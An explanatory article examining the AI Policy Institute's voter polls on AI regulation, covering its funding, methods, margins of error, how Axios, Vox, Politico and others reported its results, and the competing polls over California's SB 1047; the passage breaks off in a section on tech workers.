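# AI Policy Institute polls in the press and in policymakers' arguments

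## What is the AI Policy Institute, and how do its polls reach reporters and lawmakers?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US nonprofit that polls American voters about artificial intelligence and offers the results to reporters and lawmakers. Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur, launched it in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. AIPI argues that the most advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe and that government should set binding safety rules for the companies that build them. Large majorities of voters consistently agree in its surveys. Axios, Vox and Politico have all covered its work, and its polls became a point of dispute in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

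### Founding, aims and money

Colson came to AI policy from start-ups and effective altruism, a charitable movement that had by then made catastrophic risk from AI one of its main causes. Colson had co-founded a personal-assistant business and Reserve, a financial-technology company for countries with high inflation. A 2016 speaker biography also lists Colson as co-director of a project to start effective altruist student groups at every college, as Louise Matsakis reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) for the news site Semafor. By 2023 Colson was trying to put some distance between AIPI and the movement.

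The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) stated its purpose openly in its launch press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It complained that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and promised to be one. Its mission was to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI planned to use polling to become known as an expert on AI safety and to show politicians that most of their voters want AI slowed down, which would give them an electoral incentive to act. It admitted that AI's low salience weakened this plan, since AI weighed less with voters than other issues did.

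The same paragraphs still appeared at the end of a September 2024 release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. On its website today, the AI Policy Institute calls itself "an independent research organization" and writes about grounding decisions in the best available evidence. On a 2026 fundraising page, it tells donors that it is "helping align political incentives" through press work that raises voters' awareness and polls that show elected officials what voters want. The change from its 2023 plan is mostly a more polite tone. A pollster with a cause can still draw a decent sample and ask a fair question, but readers have a reason to look at its questions before its percentages.

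Colson told Matsakis that AIPI's initial money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The earliest public funding records are for grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute*, a second-hand copy of the fund's records, lists $142,000 for AIPI in 2024. The fund's own *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000 with Tallinn as the source, including a $200,000 grant that AIPI could get before the round ended. AIPI's fundraising page matches those amounts and reports about $2.3 million in income over twelve months, so some $0.7 million seems to have come from individual donors it does not name. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026, about a quarter of it on polling, research and events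 combined.

AIPI describes itself as a 501(c)(3), the tax status of a US charity, which permits only limited lobbying. However, the fund's list names the Hack Foundation as the recipient of the money. The foundation began as the legal home of a network of high-school coding clubs and now also acts as a fiscal sponsor, giving partner projects the benefits of its charitable status. AIPI may therefore have held its status through a sponsor, at least when that grant was made.

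In October 2023 AIPI told Matsakis that it had already met two dozen lawmakers and would soon expand into formal lobbying. A separate advocacy nonprofit, the AI Policy Network (AIPN), now does the lobbying. Colson founded AIPN and runs both organisations. The firm Skyline Capitol registered to lobby for AIPN in April 2025, and in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) it gave the subject as the opportunities and risks of transformative AI, including those from "uncontrolled superintelligence". The two nonprofits share senior staff. Mark Beall is AIPI's president, and the Federation of American Scientists lists Beall as AIPN's president of government affairs. Jeff Starr, AIPI's chief operating officer, signed AIPN's lobbying report in July 2026.

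The two groups also share an agenda. The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists work on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and on writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, into law. A month before that filing, AIPI had asked voters about both. The filing doesn't show that AIPN ordered the questions, and any group polling on AI would want to ask about current proposals. Still, AIPN's lobbyists, including two former members of Congress, had recent poll results available on measures they were working on.

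### How AIPI makes a poll

For its launch, AIPI hired YouGov, an established polling company, which questioned 1,001 voters online over four days in July 2023. AIPI later ran its own surveys. For its June 2026 survey, for example, it published the methodology, the toplines (full question wording and overall results) and the crosstabs (results by group, such as party or age) in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

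AIPI wrote the questionnaire and found respondents through Cint Exchange, which gives access to opt-in panels, pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys. On 10 and 11 June, 1,007 likely voters answered. Opt-in panels are quick, but their members aren't drawn at random, so the raw sample can differ from the population in ways the pollster then has to correct.

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the responses. If a sample has too few voters without a degree, each of them counts for more than one person and each graduate for less. AIPI weighted the June sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also included attention checks, which catch people who click through without reading, and gave those who failed less weight instead of excluding them. But weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster measures. If people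 who join survey panels feel differently about technology from others of the same age, education and vote, that difference stays in the results.

AIPI responds to this worry by citing a 2023 test, in which it had YouGov ask a separate sample some of the same questions in identical words. It reports that the results "tracked closely". This is some evidence in favour of the panels, but it is three years old, and AIPI's report omits the item-by-item comparison. The test provides no evidence about the effect of the wording, because the wording was the same in both polls. AIPI also doesn't explain how it decided who was a likely voter.

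Some of the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) poll questions make it much easier to agree than others. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), most policy proposals come with a sentence or two from supporters and another from critics. Before giving a view on mandatory safety tests, for example, respondents read that opponents expect slower innovation and too much government control. Other questions are forced choices between stated alternatives, with a "not sure" option. One sets "no regulation", with all responsibility for illegal activity on users, against "regulatory guardrails" that would stop AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control. Respondents chose guardrails by 78% to 8%. AIPI writes that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but this one offers little counterargument, since it states no cost of guardrails and no benefit of leaving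 AI unregulated.

Three items present no opposing view. In one, respondents agreed or disagreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 86% agreed, a figure AIPI put on the report's cover. Another combines a factual claim, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, with a demand that Congress address it, and respondents could give only one answer for both. People tend to agree with statements they are shown or read in a survey, so this format produces high agreement on almost any subject. AIPI states that the survey contained no push items, meaning questions whose one-sided claims move respondents towards an answer. The off-switch item probably contains too little argument to count as one, but the loss-of-control item comes closer.

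### What the margin of error covers

AIPI gives the June survey a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone could move a result. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The margin is widest when p is one half, and that is the value pollsters usually quote. With 1,007 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or ±3.1 points. AIPI's stated margin is larger, and running the formula backwards gives the sample size it implies: 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)², which is roughly 545. So the survey has about the precision of a random sample of 545 people, a little over half the number who took part.

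Weighting is the usual reason for such a loss. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more on fewer people, and their individual quirks average out less well. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose 50 respondents count for 1.5 people each and another 50 for half a person each. The weights still add up to 100, but their squares add up to 125, so the 100 interviews are about as precise as 10,000 / 125 = 80 equally weighted ones.

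The June toplines partly show this. AIPI asked about 2024 vote choice only if respondents had voted, and 823 of them had, or 82% of the sample. In the weighted results, though, 95% had voted. If 823 is a raw head count, as such figures normally are, the weighting counted the average non-voter as little more than a quarter of a respondent.

The loss varies by survey. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, an undated release of toplines, covers a poll that AIPI ran on a single day in May and weighted to the 2020 election result. That poll has the widest margin of error of the four surveys below, even though it has the most respondents.

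| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin | Margin if simple random sample | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 | ±3.3 | ±3.1 | about 880 |
| AIPI, 3 May (weighted to 2020 vote) | 1,053 | ±4.9 | ±3.0 | about 400 |
| AIPI, California, September 2024 | 1,018 | ±3.5 | ±3.1 | about 785 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 545 |

Losing precision this way is normal, even for a panel recruited at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults from such a panel. The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, and for AIPI's June survey it works out at about 1.85. AIPI published the larger margin of error instead of the more flattering ±3.1 points. Subgroup results call for more caution. The June sample had about 339 Republicans,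 and with the same loss of precision, a result for them alone has a margin of roughly ±7 points.

Even the wider margin depends on the assumption that weighting has made an opt-in panel behave like a random sample. No margin covers the effect of wording, which can be much bigger. In its June survey, AIPI asked twice about a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community, describing the ban in the same words each time but changing the alternative. 57% chose the ban over data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose it over data centres with guardrails. The 19-point difference is more than four times the stated margin, and a reporter who saw only one result could quote it accurately and still mislead readers.

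### From the questionnaire to the newsroom

AIPI hired Slingshot Strategies, a Brooklyn firm, to manage its launch and media strategy. The firm later described the work in a case study, *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*. This is a first-hand account of the firm's methods, and there is little reason to doubt it on them. Slingshot saw that editors were eager for AI stories while many journalists were still learning the subject. It picked out newly launched AI newsletters and veteran technology reporters, and regularly pitched AIPI's polls as exclusives to widely read publications. An exclusive gives one outlet the results before anyone else, in the hope that it will run a dedicated story instead of a line in a round-up. The firm pitched technology and political publications separately because they want different things from a poll.

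In addition to the exclusives, AIPI ran what it calls rapid response, in which it offered reporters a statement and an accompanying polling figure when a story about AI was shaping the news.

AIPI's choice of panels lets it poll quickly. Its June survey took two days, compared with more than a month for Annenberg's, and included a question about an executive order that White House officials were still considering. AIPI has also staggered the release of its results. It released the first findings of its July 2023 survey at the launch and held back voters' reactions to specific policies until 11 August, so that one round of interviews could be reported twice.

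Lawmakers also get the numbers directly. Slingshot says it has won the attention of House and Senate offices and met in person with the people who drive AI policy on Capitol Hill, and AIPI tells its donors that it delivers polling data to senior policymakers in both parties. Some of the samples seem designed for this audience. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports separately on voters in toss-up House districts and in states with competitive Senate races, where politicians have the most to fear from taking an unpopular position.

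Slingshot's claims of success need more caution, because the case study is an advertisement with the firm's contact details at the bottom. The results it lists are headlines from Politico, Axios, the Daily Beast and the New York television channel NY1. These show that stories ran, but not that the pitches caused them, let alone that they gave policymakers the "permission structure" for regulation that the firm claims. Slingshot has since begun selling a different kind of research, in which people talk about AI at length in their own words. The founding partner Evan Roth Smith promoted it in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, complaining that too much polling "feels and sounds the same". The firm now argues that multiple-choice questions offer no real insight into opinion on an issue moving as fast as AI.

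## How did Axios, Vox, Politico and other outlets report the findings?

### The launch poll

AIPI gave its first exclusive to Axios, which published *Exclusive poll* on 9 August 2023, the day of the launch. The article covered a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters conducted on 18–21 July. Its headline was that Americans "distrust AI giants", based on the 82% of respondents who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Further down, Axios reported the figures that other outlets would pick up: 72% wanted to slow down AI development, 8% wanted to speed it up, and 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Axios noted at the very end that AIPI "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment".

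The headline finding holds up well, even though the poll only asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement that executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". A month earlier, the polling company Ipsos had worded its question differently and found much the same, with 83% not trusting the companies developing AI to do so responsibly. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes that result. In the same Ipsos poll, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. Axios acknowledged some of this doubt by citing a KPMG study that put confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI at 49%.

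The comparison of 72% with 8% is less reliable. AI Impacts lists three questions about speed. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. In another question, 72% wanted to slow down development and deployment and 12% wanted both to go faster. In the third, 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 26% disagreed. AIPI's press release, which Axios followed, therefore seems to have combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from another. This is uncertain because *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* quotes 72% to 15% for one version, which matches none of these pairs.

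The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* printed 82% to 8%, which at least come from the same question, but it too described the 82% as preferring to slow down. A voter can want companies to go slowly and deliberately without wanting them to go slower than they do now.

Offering a middle option changes the results more than any of this. In a March 2023 poll by the research company Public First, 39% said AI should continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% faster. In the AIMS survey, also from 2023, 49% thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and only 2.5% thought it too slow. Opinion in both polls leaned the same way as in AIPI's, but the shares who wanted AI slower or thought it was developing too fast were well below 72%.

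The AI Policy Institute's launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, gives the share of voters who thought an accidental AI catastrophe was at least somewhat likely as 83% in its opening lines and 86% in its list of findings. Axios printed 86%, the correct figure. According to AI Impacts, 28% of voters thought such a catastrophe extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to 86%. Rounding could shift that sum by 1.5 points at most, so it can't explain the 83%. But the AI Policy Institute put 83% on its home page, and Time magazine repeated it a year later.

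Even the correct figure includes many people with fairly mild views, because more than a third of the 86% picked "somewhat likely". Axios's line that three in four Democrats and Republicans believe AI could threaten the existence of the human race also includes many such people. The poll measured how concerned voters were, and 33 of the 76 percentage points came from voters who were "somewhat" concerned.

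Axios also left out undecided respondents. It reported that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* added that 30% were unsure. In a telephone poll by Monmouth University in January 2023, 55% favoured a federal agency for AI modelled on the drug regulator, almost exactly AIPI's share, but 41% opposed it. The questions weren't identical, which could explain some of the difference in opposition. Still, the Monmouth result suggests that many of AIPI's unsure voters might have opposed the agency if an interviewer had pressed them, which would have reduced the ratio of support to opposition from four to one to about four to three.

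Smaller sites reported the findings even less precisely. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) described the voters as "US adults" who wanted to "slam the brakes" on AI. The blog post *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023) kept the 72% and 8% figures but replaced so many words with synonyms that it described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as warning of "tyrant legislatures".

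### Vox and the question of superintelligence

In September 2023, Sigal Samuel of Vox reported that 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. The headline was "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" The figure came from a YouGov poll of 1,118 voters, conducted for AIPI on 2–6 September, with a margin of error of ±3.2 points.

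AIPI published at least two press releases based on the same interviews. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* came out on 13 September, and *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* followed. Neither lists the superintelligence result, which went to Vox as an exclusive.

The 63% majority is clear, but "a firm no thank you" overstates it. More than a third of voters did not choose prevention, and wanting regulation to aim for prevention is a weaker position than rejecting the technology. Small changes of wording also matter. AIPI has separately reported that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans want policy to stop AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", but someone could agree with that and still want superhuman AI eventually.

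AIPI's June 2026 survey gives a better idea of how firm the refusal is. It asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research shows they would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. AIPI interprets support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. These are different questions from a different year, so they can't establish what the 63% of respondents in Vox's report meant, but the answers fit "not until it's safe" much better than an unconditional no.

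Later polling also found opposition to superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reported a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it.

The Vox story lost detail as other sites retold it. Best of AI's *AI that's smarter than humans?* kept the 63% figure and identified the respondents as voters. An article headed *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should …* named AIPI and YouGov but described the voters as Americans in general. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* quoted Samuel's argument at length but left out the percentage, the pollster and the sample.

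The September survey also includes a question that AIPI publicly defended, which it rarely does. Voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models by 47% to 23%. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or retrain it. In a note to the release, AIPI explained that most respondents probably wouldn't know about weights, so it had simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". That is reasonable in a survey of the general public, but it leaves unclear what respondents thought they were opposing.

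AIPI also reported in the release that 71% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and wanted to err on the side of caution, while 29% worried about too much caution. The two shares add up to 100%, so voters apparently couldn't say they were unsure, and the result should have carried a note saying so.

### Politico and Time in 2024

Politico's technology newsletter, Digital Future Daily, gave unsure voters more attention than anyone else did. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had recently published a bipartisan "roadmap" of priorities for AI legislation, and AIPI surveyed nearly 1,500 people about it online in early June 2024. Robertson (2024) reported the results on 13 June in *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk* and called AIPI "pro-regulation" on first mention.

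More than half of the respondents supported the roadmap and 11% opposed it, but more than a third were still unsure after hearing what was in it. About a third were also unsure about federal funding for AI research, which 45% supported and 19% opposed, and a similar share were undecided about copyright protections and about bringing AI into critical infrastructure. Robertson concluded that voters might need "a bit more education" about what the proposals would do. The newsletter gave a margin of error of 5 points, which is what a random sample of only about 380 people would have.

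Robertson also reported a party split that conflicts with AIPI's usual message of consensus. Nearly three-quarters of Democrats supported federal funding to test advanced AI for safety, but only 38% of Republicans did. Training workers for an AI economy had the support of 73% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans. The parties were closer on keeping dangerous AI away from America's adversaries, which 84% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported.

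AIPI's next exclusive was about national security. In July 2024, TIME reported on a late-June poll of 1,040 people, with a margin of error of ±3.4 points, and introduced AIPI as a nonprofit that "advocates for 'a more cautious path'". The main finding was that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME presented this as voters rejecting the industry's argument that regulation would give China the lead.

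TIME quoted both options, so readers could see that they weren't evenly matched. The careful option mentioned a benefit, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, but the fast one didn't mention the possible harm of losing a race to China. Another question in the poll did include China. Voters chose between using America's lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system and building one as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. They preferred restraint by 50% to 23%, and TIME didn't say what the remaining 27% thought. This question tests the industry's argument more closely than the one the story led with, and support for restraint was much lower, at half of voters instead of three-quarters.

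The TIME article closed with older AIPI results. It said that 82% preferred slowing down AI "to account for that risk", meaning the risk of a catastrophe. But AIPI had asked about catastrophe and about speed in separate questions, and TIME connected the answers.

### The June 2026 survey

Coverage of the June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters spread mainly through syndication. On 29 June the Star-Telegram ran a USA Today report under the title *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and the Miami Herald ran the same text. The report led with the 68% of respondents who "would support" a formal government review of the most advanced AI models before their wide release, including 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents.

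AIPI had asked those voters to choose between two approaches, not whether they supported either one. Before choosing, they read that some officials feared red tape and that others wanted a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed". The alternative was "light-touch oversight", under which companies would test their own models and the government would step in mainly after something went wrong. It got 20%, and 12% were not sure. The reporting error made little difference, because when AIPI asked directly about a formal review, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. That level of support was well within the margin of error of the share who had chosen review over light-touch oversight.

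The story reported that President Donald Trump had signed an order on 2 June asking developers to voluntarily submit models for government review. It left out AIPI's finding that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

iHeart's radio stations put out a looser version on the same day. 720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), which the site tags as AI-assisted, attributed the 68% to "Americans", though it mentioned the likely voters a paragraph later. It also reported that 47% would accept data centres whose AI met safety and security standards and that 38% would ban them. Those figures are accurate, but they come from only one of AIPI's two questions about the ban, and the station left out the 57% who chose it in the other.

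720 The Voice added that Republicans had become less sceptical of government intervention, which one survey can't establish. But AIPI's polls do show something like a reversal between the parties. In June 2026, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government safety testing of AI models, whereas two years earlier far fewer Republicans than Democrats had supported funding such tests. The 2024 question was about federal spending in a Democratic leader's plan, while the 2026 question described work already going on under a Republican president and stressed national security. Republicans may have changed their minds about AI, or they may just trust this government more than the last one.

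*Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026), on the business site Tech.co, cited a stronger result, that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted "regulatory guardrails". Respondents had chosen between guardrails and no regulation at all, the survey's most favourable comparison for guardrails, but the article didn't mention the alternative.

Reporters could easily have avoided this problem by giving the full range of results AIPI published, but none of these three articles did. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for guardrails over no regulation. It wrote on its website that the size of the majority "depends on the question". It argues that the wording doesn't change which side has the majority, since oversight won by at least five to two every time. That's a reasonable answer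 to the charge that it found one flattering wording and stuck to it, though AIPI wrote all eight questions.

### Which stories told readers enough

To judge an advocacy group's poll, readers need to know who paid for it, what the group wants, what the question was, and how many people had no opinion. A result from another pollster also helps.

| Story | AIPI's position | Question wording | Unsure voters | Another pollster |
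|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2023 | "favors a cautious approach" | Paraphrased | No | KPMG and a British survey |
| The Hill, 2023 | Not given | Paraphrased | Yes, on a federal agency | No |
| Washington Examiner, 2023 | Not given | Paraphrased | No | No |
| Robertson, Politico, 2024 | "pro-regulation" | Partly quoted | Yes, throughout | No |
| TIME, 2024 | Wants "a more cautious path" | Both options quoted in part | No | Mentioned, without figures |
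| Star-Telegram, 2026 | Not given | Winning option only | No | Gallup, on data centres |
| 720 The Voice, 2026 | Not given | Paraphrased | No | Johns Hopkins, on access to humans |
| Cawley, Tech.co, 2026 | Not given | Paraphrased | No | No |

All three outlets in the table that had an exclusive disclosed where AIPI stood, and none of the other five did. Eight stories are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason is that a reporter with an exclusive deals with AIPI directly, while someone rewriting a release or another outlet's story may never ask who is behind the numbers. AIPI's more polite tone in recent years can't fully explain the omissions, because The Hill and the Washington Examiner called it simply a think tank in 2023, when it was still blunt about its aims. AI Impacts, by contrast, included AIPI's launch poll among the surveys it rated as high quality but warned that the institute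 is "a pro-caution advocacy organization".

Hardly any of the stories compared AIPI's figures with an independent American poll on the same question, though plenty were available. For example, 70% of voters in AIPI's launch poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov put the same statement to 2,000 people in its own poll the month before, 55% agreed. Some of the gap could be because AIPI surveyed only voters, or because its questionnaire included many other questions about AI's dangers.

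More recent independent polling is closer to AIPI's findings. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of Americans held that view.

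## What happened when rival polls met in the fight over California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have required companies to write safety plans for AI models costing more than $100 million to train, test those models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The state attorney general could have held a company liable if its model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

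State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it, which in California means they promoted it alongside its author. They were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, a progressive group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. AIPI wasn't a co-sponsor, but it had already worked with Encode Justice. AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* reports their joint survey on Wiener's forerunner to SB 1047.

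### The polls

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI followed with three of its own. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision, whose partner Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. In September AIPI ran a poll whose wording Colson had worked out with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The same week, Economic Security Project Action, whose California arm co-sponsored the bill, paid for a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

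| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Margin | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77% | – |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
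| AIPI | Late August | Californians | ±4.2 | 70% | – |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 US registered voters | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

The two highest figures came from polls that described the bill in nearly identical words, one of Californians by David Binder Research and one of a national sample by YouGov four months later. Respondents read that companies would have to test for dangers such as "shutting down the power grid" or creating biological weapons, and add safeguards if they found any, but they read no argument against the bill.

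Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from a second question, which asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign or reject the bill. YouGov offered no "not sure" option, and 80% chose sign while 20% chose reject. AIPI asked Californians a similar question in July but let them say they were unsure. In that poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% didn't know. The samples and the descriptions of the bill also differed, but the missing option probably accounts for a good part of the gap in support.

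### Three descriptions of one bill

| | Chamber of Commerce | AIPI, July | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Create a "state regulatory agency" and fine "small startup companies" | Make companies "conduct safety tests" and "create liability" for catastrophic harm | Require "safety protocols", audits and certification; create a state board; allow civil suits |
| Case for | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | The same |
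| Case against | Companies would leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" | "Fear mongering", "red tape", companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | "Centralization of power within the AI industry" and harm to open-source AI |
| Left out | Safety tests, catastrophic harm, the $100 million threshold | The new state regulator, the threshold | The threshold, jobs, companies leaving |

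Before they were asked about SB 1047, respondents to the Chamber's poll read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The question about the bill then mentioned fines for startups that disobeyed "state bureaucrats", but not what the bill was meant to prevent. Few startups could have come under the bill, because it applied only to models above a certain cost. The Chamber told The American Prospect that it had taken the wording directly from the bill. The reference to bureaucrats had some basis, since the bill still included a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, when Bold Decision did its interviews.

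Rosenblatt also wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. None of the five questions in the memo asked about that concern. Respondents read the claim that such laws would do this harm and then gave their view of the bill.

AIPI's headline question was much fairer, though not neutral. Its case against the bill included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which is more an insult than a reason. The question also omitted the Frontier Model Division, the least popular of the eight provisions that AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) tested separately. The survey found 53% in favour of the division, compared with 74% for safety measures in general.

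### Which differences are real

Support rose from 59% to 65% between AIPI's July and early August polls, but the change could be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point rise.

Opposition rose as well, from 20% to 25%, while the unsure share fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% in the poll with Ball. An opinion article in The Guardian after the veto nevertheless claimed that majorities for the bill "rose over time". Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 59% in July to 70% in AIPI's late-August poll. But the rise could again be mostly due to fewer people being unsure, and support was 62% in the last statewide poll in the table.

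The 34-point gap between the Chamber's 28% and the 62% in AIPI's poll with Ball is far larger than the margin of error on that difference, which is √(3.5² + 3.1²), or about 4.7 points. Both firms interviewed about a thousand likely California voters online.

By far the most likely cause of the difference between the two polls is what respondents read before they answered. Legislators amended the bill between the polls, on 15 August, but that can't explain much of the difference. AIPI's early August poll, which ended four days before the Chamber's began and was about the same version of the bill, found 65% support.

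### The poll with Dean Ball

Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and was sceptical of regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute presented its collaboration with him as a response to criticism of earlier polls on the bill.

This poll is the best evidence of the three. A critic helped shape the questions, which covered the state board and the lawsuits as well as the safety rules. AIPI also ran the poll after the legislature had settled the final text. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

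The blog Astral Codex Ten described the poll as an adversarial collaboration "between both sides", which overstates how fully it represented the bill's opponents. Ball was one critic, with a particular worry about open-source AI and concentrated power. The first question omitted the Chamber's main argument, that companies and jobs would leave, and presented the supporters' argument last. Respondents also saw the bill's official name, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation".

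In other questions, support varied with what voters heard. When respondents weighed further arguments, including that lawmakers should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to Washington, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. AIPI then named people and groups on each side, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco Mayor London Breed against the bill, and Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for it. After that, 48% sided with supporters, 33% sided with opponents and 19% were unsure.

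Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill at first, but only 50% took the supporters' side in this item. Pelosi's name may have contributed to the drop. The arguments attached to the names may have too, because this was also where respondents read that the bill would burden startups and stifle innovation. The business case against SB 1047 seems to have persuaded some voters when they heard both sides, but far too few to produce the Chamber's result.

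The two polls also seem to conflict on who should regulate. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI policy was best handled federally and 25% preferred the state. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only federal rules. Both results can be true, since a voter may prefer a federal law but still want a state one if Congress doesn't act.

AIPI's release quotes neither Ball nor Colson on what the results meant. After the veto, Ball wrote an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. In the quoted passage, Ball doesn't mention the poll but treats the public as wary of AI. Ball warned that "public sentiment about AI" might make a broad anti-technology alliance the easiest course for safety advocates, and urged them to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead, such as audits or whistleblower protections. Ball seems to have accepted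 that regulation was popular without thinking this made the bill a good one.

Even a perfectly balanced question couldn't show what Californians thought of SB 1047 before the survey. AIPI's release doesn't report how many respondents had heard of the bill. The Chamber found that 87% had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but people can hear about AI without following a state bill. Voters new to the subject gave an opinion after reading about 140 words. The 62% therefore estimates support among likely voters after a short briefing, and some of that support was probably soft. In AIPI's July survey, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% thought their state representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure.

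### The tech workers

AIPI's release on the July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, reported that 64% of tech workers supported the bill and 17% opposed it. The crosstabs don't give the number of tech workers surveyed, but it's possible to estimate it.

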